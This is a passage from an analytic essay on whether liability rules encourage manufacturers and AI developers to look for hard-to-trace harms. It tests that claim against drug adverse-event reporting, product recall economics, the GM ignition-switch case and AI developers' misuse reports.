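Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* (2026), finds that looking for problems can either raise or lower the chance of being caught, whereas Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that it can only raise it. She studies harms that nobody could have known about until some consumers had suffered them, under strict liability with ordinary compensation. A seller may secretly test more than is good for society, because if it finds a danger it can withdraw or repair the product before the public works out what happened. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

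A developer that runs its own model may have reason both to monitor it and to keep the findings secret. It can replace a harmful version overnight, and users may not notice the change. If the repair is cheap and few employees know about the investigation, investigating quietly could reduce both the number of future victims and the chance that anyone connects earlier victims to the model. So a developer that publishes nothing about its monitoring may still monitor extensively. But its findings would not reach the people already harmed or other developers whose models have the same fault.

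Lee finds that strict liability can produce the right amount of testing only if damages are punitive and vary with the circumstances. Immunity would achieve the same result more simply. But the immunity she considers covers harm that was unknowable when the early consumers suffered it. If legislators extended it to harms that a developer could have found by looking, they would reward the ignorance that Wagner describes.

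### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

The analysis so far assumes the developer would be liable. But often a deployer, such as a doctor who uses a model to help with a diagnosis, stands between the model and the victim. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask which of the two should pay when a model produces a plausible but false answer and a client is harmed. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the deployer can't observe how much. The deployer can check the answer, at some cost and not always successfully.

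If the deployer is liable, it has the right incentive to check answers and to decide when to rely on them, but the developer then has no liability to make it invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable gets it to invest, but the deployer may stop checking because someone else will pay for its mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the deployer should be liable only if this makes it check and the checking is critical. Once models are accurate enough to work without supervision, the developer should be liable.

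A more accurate model can leave clients worse off if its accuracy leads the deployer to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Better human checkers can also do harm, because a developer that expects them to catch errors may invest less in accuracy.

In this model, a bad outcome is visible, and a court can assign the loss to one party or the other. When a harm is untraceable, it matters less which party is liable, because the victim can't win against either. The two parties also look for different things. A doctor who checks an answer may catch an invented study before it affects a patient, but she sees too few patients to notice that the AI's advice slightly raises the rate of a common illness. Finding that increase requires combining records from many deployers, and no deployer has a reason to do this under a rule that makes each responsible for its own cases.

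## Testing the claim against drug safety reporting

Drug makers face a problem similar to that of AI developers because some harms appear only after release, and each doctor sees only a few patients on any one drug. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) reports that clinical trials enrol at most about 5,000 patients. They can therefore miss a side effect that strikes fewer than about 1 in 1,700 people. At exactly that rate, about one in twenty trials of 5,000 patients would produce no cases. Governments have therefore spent some sixty years building systems to collect cases after release. If the claim about untraceable harms is right, these systems should work much better for rare, distinctive injuries than for a small rise in a common illness, and manufacturers should be slow to look for such a rise.

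### How a report reaches the regulator

The main method is spontaneous reporting, in which someone who suspects a drug has harmed a patient decides to tell the authorities. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first such systems in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

The person who notices a drug reaction often has no duty to report it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts voluntary reports from the public, either directly or through the manufacturer, which must pass them on. In Canada, only the industry had to report until the *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2019) extended the duty to hospitals. Companies are also the main channel for other people's reports. Health professionals were the source of 69% of the reports Canada received in 2012, but 84% of all reports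 arrived through a drug company, according to the Fraser Institute's *'Transparent' campaign promise should apply to drug reaction reporting in Canada*.

*Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a federal rule, requires US manufacturers to promptly review all information they receive about harm to patients, from any source. If an event is serious and unexpected, they must report it within 15 calendar days. "Serious" covers death, hospital admission, lasting disability and birth defects, among other things, and "unexpected" means the drug's labelling does not list the event. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. Companies must keep their records for ten years.

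The rule avoids some of the difficulties a court would face. A company must normally report an event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, and may deny that the report is an admission that the drug was responsible. But if the event comes from a study of a drug already on sale, the company must report it within 15 days only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. One heart attack in a study of elderly patients may give the company little basis for that conclusion.

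The reporting duty also begins only when the manufacturer receives information. The manufacturer must have written procedures for surveillance, but the rule contains no general duty to search for harm. A rise in the rate of a known side effect does not trigger a 15-day report either, although an earlier FDA rule made a "significant increase" reportable.

### How many reactions go missing

To calculate an underreporting rate, the fraction of events that never reached the reporting system, researchers need a second, fuller count of those events. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had obtained such a count through intensive data collection. The methods varied, but generally involved monitoring in hospitals or general practices. The underreporting rate for each study was the percentage of the reactions found this way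 that had not reached the local, regional or national reporting system.

The median share of adverse reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious reactions.

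Canadian researchers found similar gaps in the reporting of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that is nearly always caused by a drug and affects about one person in a million each year. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) found 25 reports to the national programme over six years. Hospitals recorded 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers milder conditions, and the researchers estimated that 674 of these (15.5%) were for toxic epidermal necrolysis. By that estimate, doctors and companies had reported 4% of cases. The 14 burn centres that supplied figures had treated 250 cases, which would put the reported share at 10%.

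Later work suggests that reporting rates differ widely between drugs, which a single percentage does not show. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared reports of known side effects with the number expected from how much each drug was used. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For five other widely used drugs, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices estimated that there were 276,000 serious events in the United States in 2017 and that about 1% of them reached the FDA, according to *Serious drug side effects likely underreported to FDA, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

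Mild and familiar reactions are especially likely to go unreported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, telephoned 246 patients who were using a glaucoma medicine and learned of 94 reactions in 60 days. The company they work for had sold about 195 million daily doses of the medicine in more than five years and received only 75 spontaneous reports about it, which suggests that spontaneous reporting missed nearly all reactions. But 25% of the spontaneous reports concerned reactions not listed on the label, compared with 3% of the reactions found by telephone.

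All these percentages leave out untraceable harms, which matter most to the claim about developers. A study can count a reaction as unreported only if its researchers have recognised it as a reaction or already know how often the drug causes it. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks and nobody suspects it, the extra heart attacks are not counted. The 94% figure therefore measures only how often people fail to report harms that somebody could identify.

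### Why doctors and patients do not report

Researchers have mostly studied underreporting by asking health professionals about it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 such studies. Ignorance of what to report or how to report it appeared in 86% of the studies, "lethargy", which includes lack of time and forgetfulness, in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. In the studies that measured how many respondents gave each reason, an average of about 38% cited ignorance, 33% lethargy and 20% legal fears.

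Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) found in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* that many did not know they could report, or believed it was the doctor's job.

The difficulty of tracing harm also discourages reporting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 66% of physicians named uncertainty about the cause as a reason for not reporting. Their uncertainty is reasonable. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a large trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients had received the drug, attributed five deaths to it. Three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

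Training increases reporting, though the evidence is weak. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi et al., 2024) pooled five studies in which staff received a teaching session, a reminder card and a report form. The number of reports roughly tripled, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6 times. The reviewers found the evidence on regulations combined with financial incentives too poor to tell whether the combination had any effect.

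After Canada's mandate for hospitals to report drug reactions took effect in December 2019, hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program*, as quoted by the Western Standard. Hospitals evidently sent more reports, but their share of reports doesn't measure how many reactions they still left out. RAPS (2015) reported that the physician Corinne Hohl had pointed out a gap in the law, which requires hospitals to report the reactions they document but doesn't require them to document reactions. The evaluation also describes staff having to enter faxed reports by hand.

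Most of the missing reports, then, are missing because clinicians and patients never filed them. The 94% figure measures lost information and does not prove that manufacturers chose ignorance. Manufacturers may still benefit from underreporting and have little reason to end it, but showing that requires evidence about what they did.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Two drug disasters show how much the type of harm affects its discovery. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked it to missing or severely shortened limbs in newborns. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November, about four years after launch. The usual estimate is that it injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, not counting miscarriages,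 but nobody kept a complete register at the time.

This was a signature harm. Such malformations were so rare that a doctor who saw several in a short time knew something was wrong and could ask the mothers what they had taken. Discovering the link did not require a reporting system, although a good one might have revealed it sooner.

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, raised the rate of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who took it. The FDA approved it in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to show whether this was true. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after approval. By then another Merck trial, testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon,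 had recorded heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, with about 1,300 patients in each group.

The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They had to combine relative risks from trials with an assumed background rate and the number of prescriptions, so an error in any of these would change the total. The estimate doesn't show which patients Vioxx harmed, and a cardiologist treating one of them would have seen an ordinary heart attack in someone of the usual age.

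The two drugs support the claim's account of detection. A few alert doctors could find the first harm, but establishing the second took randomised trials with thousands of patients, even though a reporting system had been running for decades. The time each drug spent on the market is weaker evidence, because the difference between four years and five is small and many other things affected it, including how fast sales grew.

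Vioxx fits the claim about liability less well. The relative risk in the colon trial was 1.92, which gives an attributable share of 48%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. Yet in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits, without admitting fault. Thousands of plaintiffs with a common illness can therefore obtain money once there is good evidence that a product causes it. But the decisive evidence came from Merck's own trial, which it had run to look for a new use for the drug. A company without that commercial reason might not have run such a large trial, and the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case.

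### Looking for patterns in the reports

Regulators do not rely on reading reports one at a time. In disproportionality analysis, they check whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug and a million about all others:

| Number of reports | Heart attack | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
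| New drug | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Heart attacks make up 2.2% of the reports about the new drug and 2.0% of the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(22 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1.1

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. The new drug falls far short of this threshold. If heart attacks had made up the normal share of its reports, there would have been 20 of them, and chance alone often changes a count of that size by four or five.

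Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reports describe toxic epidermal necrolysis, compared with 1,000 of the million other reports. The ratio is 2% ÷ 0.1%, or 20, and the signal is obvious. Reyes, Kortepeter and Muñoz call reports made after approval "particularly vital" in detecting such serious skin reactions.

Underreporting alone does not hide a signature harm. If a drug causes 100 cases of a very rare reaction and doctors report only 6%, the regulator still receives six reports, which may be enough to detect the problem. Similarly, according to testimony in Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca, spontaneous reporting exists to catch early signals and works best for serious events that follow soon after a dose.

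Better reporting would not be enough to show that a drug causes a modest rise in a common illness. With a hundred times as many reports on the new drug, the regulator would have 2,200 reports of heart attacks where it expected 2,000. Chance could no longer explain the difference, but the ratio of actual to expected reports would still be 1.1. Older patients, a news story about heart risks or a shortage of reports about other side effects could each produce a ratio of that size.

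The example also assumes, optimistically, that doctors report the extra heart attacks as readily as any others. A doctor with no reason to suspect the drug will probably not report them. The same would be true of the chatbot that slightly raises its users' risk of depression. Even if all 11,000 users with a serious episode filed a report, no one could tell from the reports alone that the normal number was 10,000.

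### Searching health records and ordering studies

Active surveillance does not wait for someone to become suspicious. In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress required the FDA to build a system for searching health records, with a target of 100 million patients by 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, draws largely on health insurers' records, which show both the drugs a patient collected and the diagnoses that followed. The FDA sends a query to participating organisations, which run it on their own data and return only summary results. The system can compare the rate of an illness among people who take a drug with the rate among similar people who take something else.

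Sentinel has helped both to measure harms and to check whether suspected ones were real. Its pilot version found that the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq caused about 1.5 extra cases of a type of bowel obstruction for every 100,000 infants who received a first dose. When the FDA received a surge of reports of bleeding in patients on the new blood thinner dabigatran, the pilot found that patients on the drug bled no more often than patients starting warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors may have been more inclined to report bleeding on a new drug. A later FDA study of older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran but less in the brain, so the result depended partly on which patients were compared.

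Databases of this size can supply the 1.6 million people per group needed to detect the chatbot's 10% effect, but the comparison may still be unfair because insurance records contain little about smoking, diet or medicines bought without a prescription. They do, however, link product use to later illness, which chatbot records do not.

The 2007 law also let the FDA order a manufacturer to study a drug after approval if reports and Sentinel were not enough to assess a known or suspected serious risk. This creates a duty to look for harm, but it depends on enforcement and on the regulator having some reason for concern. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 post-approval studies that the FDA had required, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth.

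### What manufacturers did with what they knew

There is less evidence about manufacturers' own conduct than about missing reports, and it consists mostly of individual cases. Lexchin cites documented instances in which companies were late in giving the FDA data on deaths, which made a drug look safer than it was. His sources are studies of Vioxx, in trials on patients with Alzheimer's disease and memory problems, and of the asthma drug salmeterol.

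He also describes how the manufacturer of dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug, reported the drug's harms to the regulator. Doctors already knew that it could cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs, but damage to heart valves was a new finding. Lexchin says that many of the reports listed the known condition first and the valve damage second, "possibly in order to downplay" the discovery. The company had passed on the information, as the law required, but the order made the new finding easier to overlook.

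After the trial published in 2000, the FDA wanted to add a warning about heart risks to Vioxx's label. Following more than a year of negotiations over the industry's objections, the information appeared in the label's less prominent "precautions" section, which described its clinical significance as unknown.

All these companies already had the damaging information. Their behaviour fits the prediction that findings are harmful to a manufacturer, which indirectly supports the idea that some manufacturers would prefer not to have such findings. It does not show a company declining to investigate, which would leave far less evidence. These cases also can't be used to estimate how common such conduct is, because cases exposed by lawsuits and investigations are not a random sample.

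Some manufacturers do look for harms, as the glaucoma study shows. The researchers worked in the company's own drug safety department, and they published figures showing that its reporting system had missed almost all adverse reactions. But every reaction they found by telephone was mild, so the findings exposed the company to little risk.

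## Testing the claim against product recalls

Monitoring is worth little to a company that will not act on what it finds. Product recalls show how manufacturers behave once they have evidence of a defect in a product that customers already own.

The manufacturer can keep selling the product unchanged, warn the owners, offer a repair, or recall the product. A warning costs least but often does little good. US law requires carmakers to correct any known safety defect, and since 1974 they have had to pay for the repair. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can order a recall if a company refuses. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) reports that manufacturers started more than 84% of car recalls themselves. But those recalls averaged about 18,000 vehicles, compared with 90,000 for the ones NHTSA started, so the regulator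 seems to matter most when the correction is expensive.

### Why a recall can cost more than silence

Liability might be expected to make manufacturers recall products too readily. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that it can do the opposite. His mechanism has four steps:

1. A manufacturer sells a product that everyone believes is safe, then privately learns that it may be dangerous.
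2. If it keeps selling, it earns more revenue. It will have to pay some past and future victims, but many will never prove what injured them.
3. If it recalls the product, it prevents future injuries. But the public treats the recall as a confession, so past users sue who would otherwise have stayed at home, including some whose injuries had another cause.
4. Nothing the manufacturer does now can undo past injuries, yet the recall raises what it pays for them. It therefore keeps selling some products that it should withdraw.

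The mathematics needs five quantities. *V* is the value of continued sales, which the manufacturer receives as revenue, and *r* is the probability that the product is dangerous. *H* is the total loss from the relevant type of injury among the next group of buyers if it is. The product causes only a share *s* of those injuries, and *a* is the number of past sales divided by the number still to come. Ben-Shahar assumes that a share *s* of victims win damages without a recall, and that all of them win after one. Society benefits from a recall if:

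*V* < *rsH*

The manufacturer will recall only if:

*V* < *rH* × [*s* − *a*(1 − *s*)]

The subtracted term is the extra bill for past injuries. Suppose continued sales are worth $25 million, the product has a 50% chance of being dangerous, *H* is $100 million, *s* is 60%, and past sales equal future sales.

| $ million | Keep selling | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value of further sales | 25 | 0 |
| Expected harm to future buyers | 30 | 0 |
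| **Net result for society** | **−5** | **0** |
| Expected damages to past buyers | 30 | 50 |
| Expected damages to future buyers | 30 | 0 |
| **Net result for the manufacturer** | **−35** | **−50** |

The recall would leave society $5 million better off and the manufacturer $15 million worse off.

The manufacturer also has no reason to pay for a safety study. Even if the study proved that this product was dangerous, the manufacturer would lose $95 million by continuing to sell it and $100 million by recalling it, so it would ignore the result. The same study is worth up to $12.5 million to society, because it might show that the product is safe to keep on the market.

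The distortion grows as harm becomes harder to trace to the product. With the chatbot's attributable share of 9.1%, the bracket in the manufacturer's condition falls to zero once past sales reach a tenth of future sales, and the manufacturer then wouldn't recall the product even if the product had stopped earning money. That result depends heavily on the assumption that every victim wins after a recall, which is unlikely for a common illness in a court that applies the doubling test. But a smaller increase in successful lawsuits can still deter a recall. In the table's example, the manufacturer would keep selling if a recall raised the share of victims who win from 60% to 71%.

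Ben-Shahar's evidence for the surge comes from drugs. When Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, nobody had sued over it, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits. These figures support the third step of the mechanism but don't show that the prospect of lawsuits delayed the recall.

He also finds that the incentive to recall weakens the longer a product has been on sale, because the pool of past victims grows. California's Supreme Court had assumed the reverse in a 1974 case, reasoning that a manufacturer facing more liability would be more eager to act. That would be true if the recall had no effect on who sued. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a partial remedy. It stops plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove that the product was defective, but it can't stop the recall from alerting them and their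 lawyers.

### Buying products back and warning owners

While Ben-Shahar concentrates on future sales, Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, considers the products people already own. In her model, the manufacturer learns how dangerous the product is after selling it and can offer to buy it back. Owners value the product differently, so some should keep using it despite the risk and others should stop.

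Suppose the expected harm is $80 per owner, and the value owners place on continued use is spread evenly between $20 and $120. The 60% of owners who value the product at less than $80 should give it up. Under strict liability the manufacturer pays for all injuries, so owners will return the product only if the refund exceeds what it is worth to them. An $80 refund would bring back all the products that should be returned but save the manufacturer nothing. The manufacturer saves the most by offering $50, which saves it $30 on each of the 30% of products that come back, or $9 per owner.

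The manufacturer will therefore offer a buyback only if contacting owners costs less than $9 each. Society would gain $18 per owner if all the owners who should stop using the product did so. So the offer is too low and buybacks are too rare, even when victims can easily prove their cases.

A duty to warn after sale, enforced through a negligence rule, solves both problems in Spier's model. The manufacturer pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. In the example, it must warn if reaching owners costs less than $18 each, and it will comply because staying silent would expose it to $80 in liability per owner. Warned owners bear the risk themselves, so those who value the product at less than $80 stop using it. More than 30 US states have adopted some version of this duty since the American Law Institute endorsed it in 1998.

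Spier concedes that a court would need to know how risky the product is, how much owners value it and what it costs to reach them, and calls these assumptions "heroic". The model also assumes that the manufacturer learns of the danger without effort or expense, so it leaves out the incentive to stay ignorant. The American Law Institute's wording weakens that incentive because it covers risks that the seller "reasonably should know" about.

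Spier suggests that multiplying damages could encourage recalls where victims struggle to link their injuries to a product. Ben-Shahar thinks a multiplier would make matters worse, because a manufacturer could still avoid it by keeping quiet. Who is right depends on how many victims would have sued without the recall. That number is close to zero for an untraceable harm, which favours Ben-Shahar's view.

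Reaching owners is often difficult, though in 2000 Williams-Sonoma used credit card records to trace nearly 1,000 buyers of a faulty gas grill and got back all but two grills. BernzOMatic offered $250 for the return of a $35 heater linked to almost forty deaths, yet by one estimate more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters remained in use. About a third of recalled vehicles never get the repair.

### What recalls cost carmakers

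If recalls are very expensive for shareholders, companies have a strong reason to make safe products but also a reason to avoid discovering defects. Economists have tried to measure the cost with event studies, which compare a company's share price movements around a recall announcement with its normal movements.

According to Marcus and Bromiley, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied 116 major recalls by the three biggest US carmakers between 1967 and 1981 and found that the fall in company value was nearly seven times the direct cost of a recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, re-examined the recalls from 1975 to 1981. They corrected the classifications and removed recalls too close together to separate their effects, which cut the sample from 63 to 29. According to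 Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, the average loss over the 11 trading days around a recall fell from 2.48% to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Marcus and Bromiley ran their own test on 119 major recalls by four US carmakers in selected years between 1967 and 1983. Share prices fell 0.72% over the day before and the day of the announcement, then rose 0.89% about a week later. Most of the initial fall came from Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy for part of the period. In nearly 40% of cases the shares did better than normal when the news came out, so a manager watching individual recalls might conclude that investors didn't mind them.

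Because some investors may have expected the recalls, Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, limited their test to 91 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. They found a similar rebound. They point out that a company should multiply the loss from a recall by the probability of being caught, and conclude that share prices deter defects only when enforcement is vigorous.

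Studies with larger samples have not supported the original estimate. Stephan's undergraduate thesis found no average effect in 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016, and Guo found a negative but statistically insignificant effect in 1,165 recalls between 2000 and 2021. Other work does find losses, including a study of six American and Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992, described in UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*.

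On balance, an ordinary car recall seems to cost shareholders little. This weakens the idea that carmakers avoid looking for defects because they fear recalls in general. It bears less on Ben-Shahar's mechanism, which applies to products that have already injured many people without anyone noticing. Most car recalls don't involve such products, and event studies can't include the recalls that companies decided against. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* summarises a study of 280 recalls, which found that starting a recall voluntarily was best for a company's long-term value. Selection affects this result too, because manufacturers tend to volunteer for the cheaper recalls.

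Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses share-price reactions to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. In his model, a recall reveals that the firm made too little effort, and the ideal policy taxes recalls while paying firms a steady subsidy. The tax would encourage careful manufacturing, but if firms can choose whether to reveal a defect, the tax would also penalise the disclosure that Ben-Shahar wants to make cheaper.

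Companies seem to care about when they announce a recall. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues studied 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013 in *Hiding in the Herd* and found that about 73% came in clusters, with one company's recall followed by others within weeks. The fall in share price was up to 67% larger after the first recall in a cluster than after those that followed. A company that knows of a defect can therefore gain by waiting for a competitor to announce a recall first. Clusters could also form because one recall prompts other companies to check the same part, so they don't prove that anyone waited on purpose.

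To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know when each company learned of its defect. Wowak, who co-wrote the study, told Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report this date, whereas the FDA's data make it possible to measure the delay.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Lawsuits can force a recall that a company would not have started. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) describes the typical sequence. Injured people sue, a large verdict attracts news coverage, and campaigners then push NHTSA to investigate. The verdict also encourages other victims to call a lawyer. The process depends on somebody suspecting the car, which took years in the case of General Motors (GM).

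The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, steering and braking became much harder, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM's own records contained most of the explanation. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated for the company's board, reported in 2014 that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 even though it fell short of GM's specification. Customers complained of stalling soon after the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. GM's engineers had classed stalling as an inconvenience and hadn't realised that it disabled the airbags, so they rejected several fixes over cost and delay. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number.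 Colleagues who later investigated the airbag failures saw that newer cars were not affected but couldn't work out why, because the part number was the same.

The crashes had many other possible explanations. Some drivers had been speeding or drinking, some victims had not worn seat belts, and more than 30,000 people a year were dying on US roads anyway. But after a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers, a Wisconsin state trooper wrote a report linking the position of the key to the failure of the airbags. GM received a copy in 2007, but nobody there acted on it.

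A lawsuit exposed the change of part. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Cobalt crashed, and her parents' lawyer hired an engineer to examine the wreck. The engineer bought a replacement switch with the same part number and found that it was different inside. The lawyer confronted GM's engineer with this in April 2013. GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars.

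At first GM linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then set up a compensation programme under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who had to decide every claim individually. He received 4,343 claims and accepted 399, including 124 for deaths. The death count rose nearly tenfold partly because of this case-by-case review. But Feinberg also used broader criteria than GM, which had left out some back-seat passengers, and the offer of money brought families forward. The true number could be lower than 124, because some accepted crashes may have had another cause, or higher, because some families may have scrapped the car before anyone mentioned the switch.

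GM paid about $595 million through the compensation programme. It also paid $900 million to resolve a criminal case, $575 million to settle claims by shareholders and other crash victims, $120 million to US states, and $35 million to NHTSA as a fine, for a total of about $2.2 billion. In an internal document from 2005, GM estimated that a better switch would cost about 90 cents per car. At that price, better switches for all the cars GM later recalled would have cost roughly $2.3 million.

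GM paid such a large bill only because one lawyer kept the wreck and paid for an engineer, so the bill is weak evidence against the claim that hidden harms cost companies nothing. For most of the previous decade, GM had faced occasional lawsuits, which it could settle one at a time.

Accounts differ on how far GM chose not to know about the defect. Valukas blamed poor communication and a failure to take responsibility, and found no company-wide cover-up. Prosecutors said GM hid the defect from its regulator starting in about spring 2012. Valukas also reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, though he found no evidence of such an instruction. Avoiding notes is close to the behaviour the claim predicts, and GM's records later became the main evidence against it.

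### Early-warning reports from carmakers

Since 2003, US carmakers have had to send NHTSA data that might reveal a defect, even if they haven't acknowledged one. Congress ordered this in the TREAD Act of 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers, had led to 271 reported deaths in the United States. Ford had already replaced the tyres in several other countries without telling NHTSA. In 1998, an analyst at the insurer State Farm had noticed a pattern across 21 claims that no single driver or dealer could have seen.

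A manufacturer of at least 5,000 cars a year now has to report every quarter:

- each claim or notice that blames a death or injury on a possible defect in its vehicles;
- the number of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of problems from dealers, fleets and the company's own staff;
- copies of many of the field reports that did not come from dealers;
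- how many vehicles of each model and model year it has produced.

The company must sort the counts by model and by the part or problem involved, such as steering, airbags or fire. Smaller manufacturers report only claims about deaths. Companies must also tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding to conduct a safety recall abroad, if they sell the same vehicle in the United States.

This design improves on drug reporting in two ways. Production figures let the regulator calculate a rate, such as complaints per 1,000 cars, and compare it with the rate for similar models. Warranty claims and complaints can also reveal a fault before it injures anyone, because a driver whose engine stalls will take the car to a dealer even if there was no crash.

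The rules require a manufacturer to report a death only if someone alleges that its car was at fault, whether or not the manufacturer agrees. A family that blames a fatal crash on a wet road does not send a claim, so the death never enters the quarterly report. The rules also don't require the company to search its own data for patterns.

Even good data need someone to interpret them. In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A review panel declined to open one because it decided that the cars did not stand out from comparable models. The counts also separated stalling from airbag problems, which made it harder to see that one part was causing both. Some carmakers have since admitted leaving deaths and injuries out of their reports.

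### How far the comparison with AI holds

A developer that runs its own model can replace it for every user at once, so the cost of reaching owners that Spier describes almost disappears. A quiet update may also avoid the surge of lawsuits that Ben-Shahar describes. Both differences from cars strengthen the developer's incentive to repair the model, and therefore to monitor it.

Regulators can require a company to announce a defect even when it fixes the defect remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over weak safeguards in its Autopilot driver-assistance system and corrected most of them with a software update. NHTSA still treated this as a recall, so Tesla had to describe the defect publicly and notify owners. *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) points out that agencies use terms such as "recall", "correction" and "market withdrawal"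 for what seem to be similar events. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which model changes developers must announce, since they update their models often and for many reasons.

Developers cannot recall published weights. They can only release a safer version and warn people about the old one. The weights are more like the unreturned heaters than the Cobalt, although weights, unlike heaters, can also be copied.

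Car crashes and chatbot harms differ most in the evidence available. A crash happens at a known time and leaves a wreck, which may contain the faulty part and an event data recorder. Police usually investigate if someone dies, and NHTSA now requires separate reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. Melton's switch could be compared with another years after her death. If a chatbot contributes to depression, there may be no particular moment of injury, and the developer may have deleted the conversations or retired the model.

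The harm from the ignition switch was therefore traceable, although it took about a decade to trace. An engineer who knew which part to examine could explain an individual crash, but knowing which chatbot to examine would not by itself explain an individual case of depression.

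## Testing the claim against what AI developers monitor and what incident databases record

If untraceable harms weaken the incentive to monitor, developers should look hardest for harms that someone could trace to their models or that the law makes them report. They should do least about harms spread thinly over many users, and be especially wary of studies whose results could help people sue them. These predictions are hard to test because developers do not publish their monitoring budgets, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to disclose.

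### Reports on misuse

Developers report most regularly on people who abuse their models. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described shutting down more than 40 networks of accounts, including some that ran scams and propaganda campaigns. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 targets to a group backed by the Chinese state.

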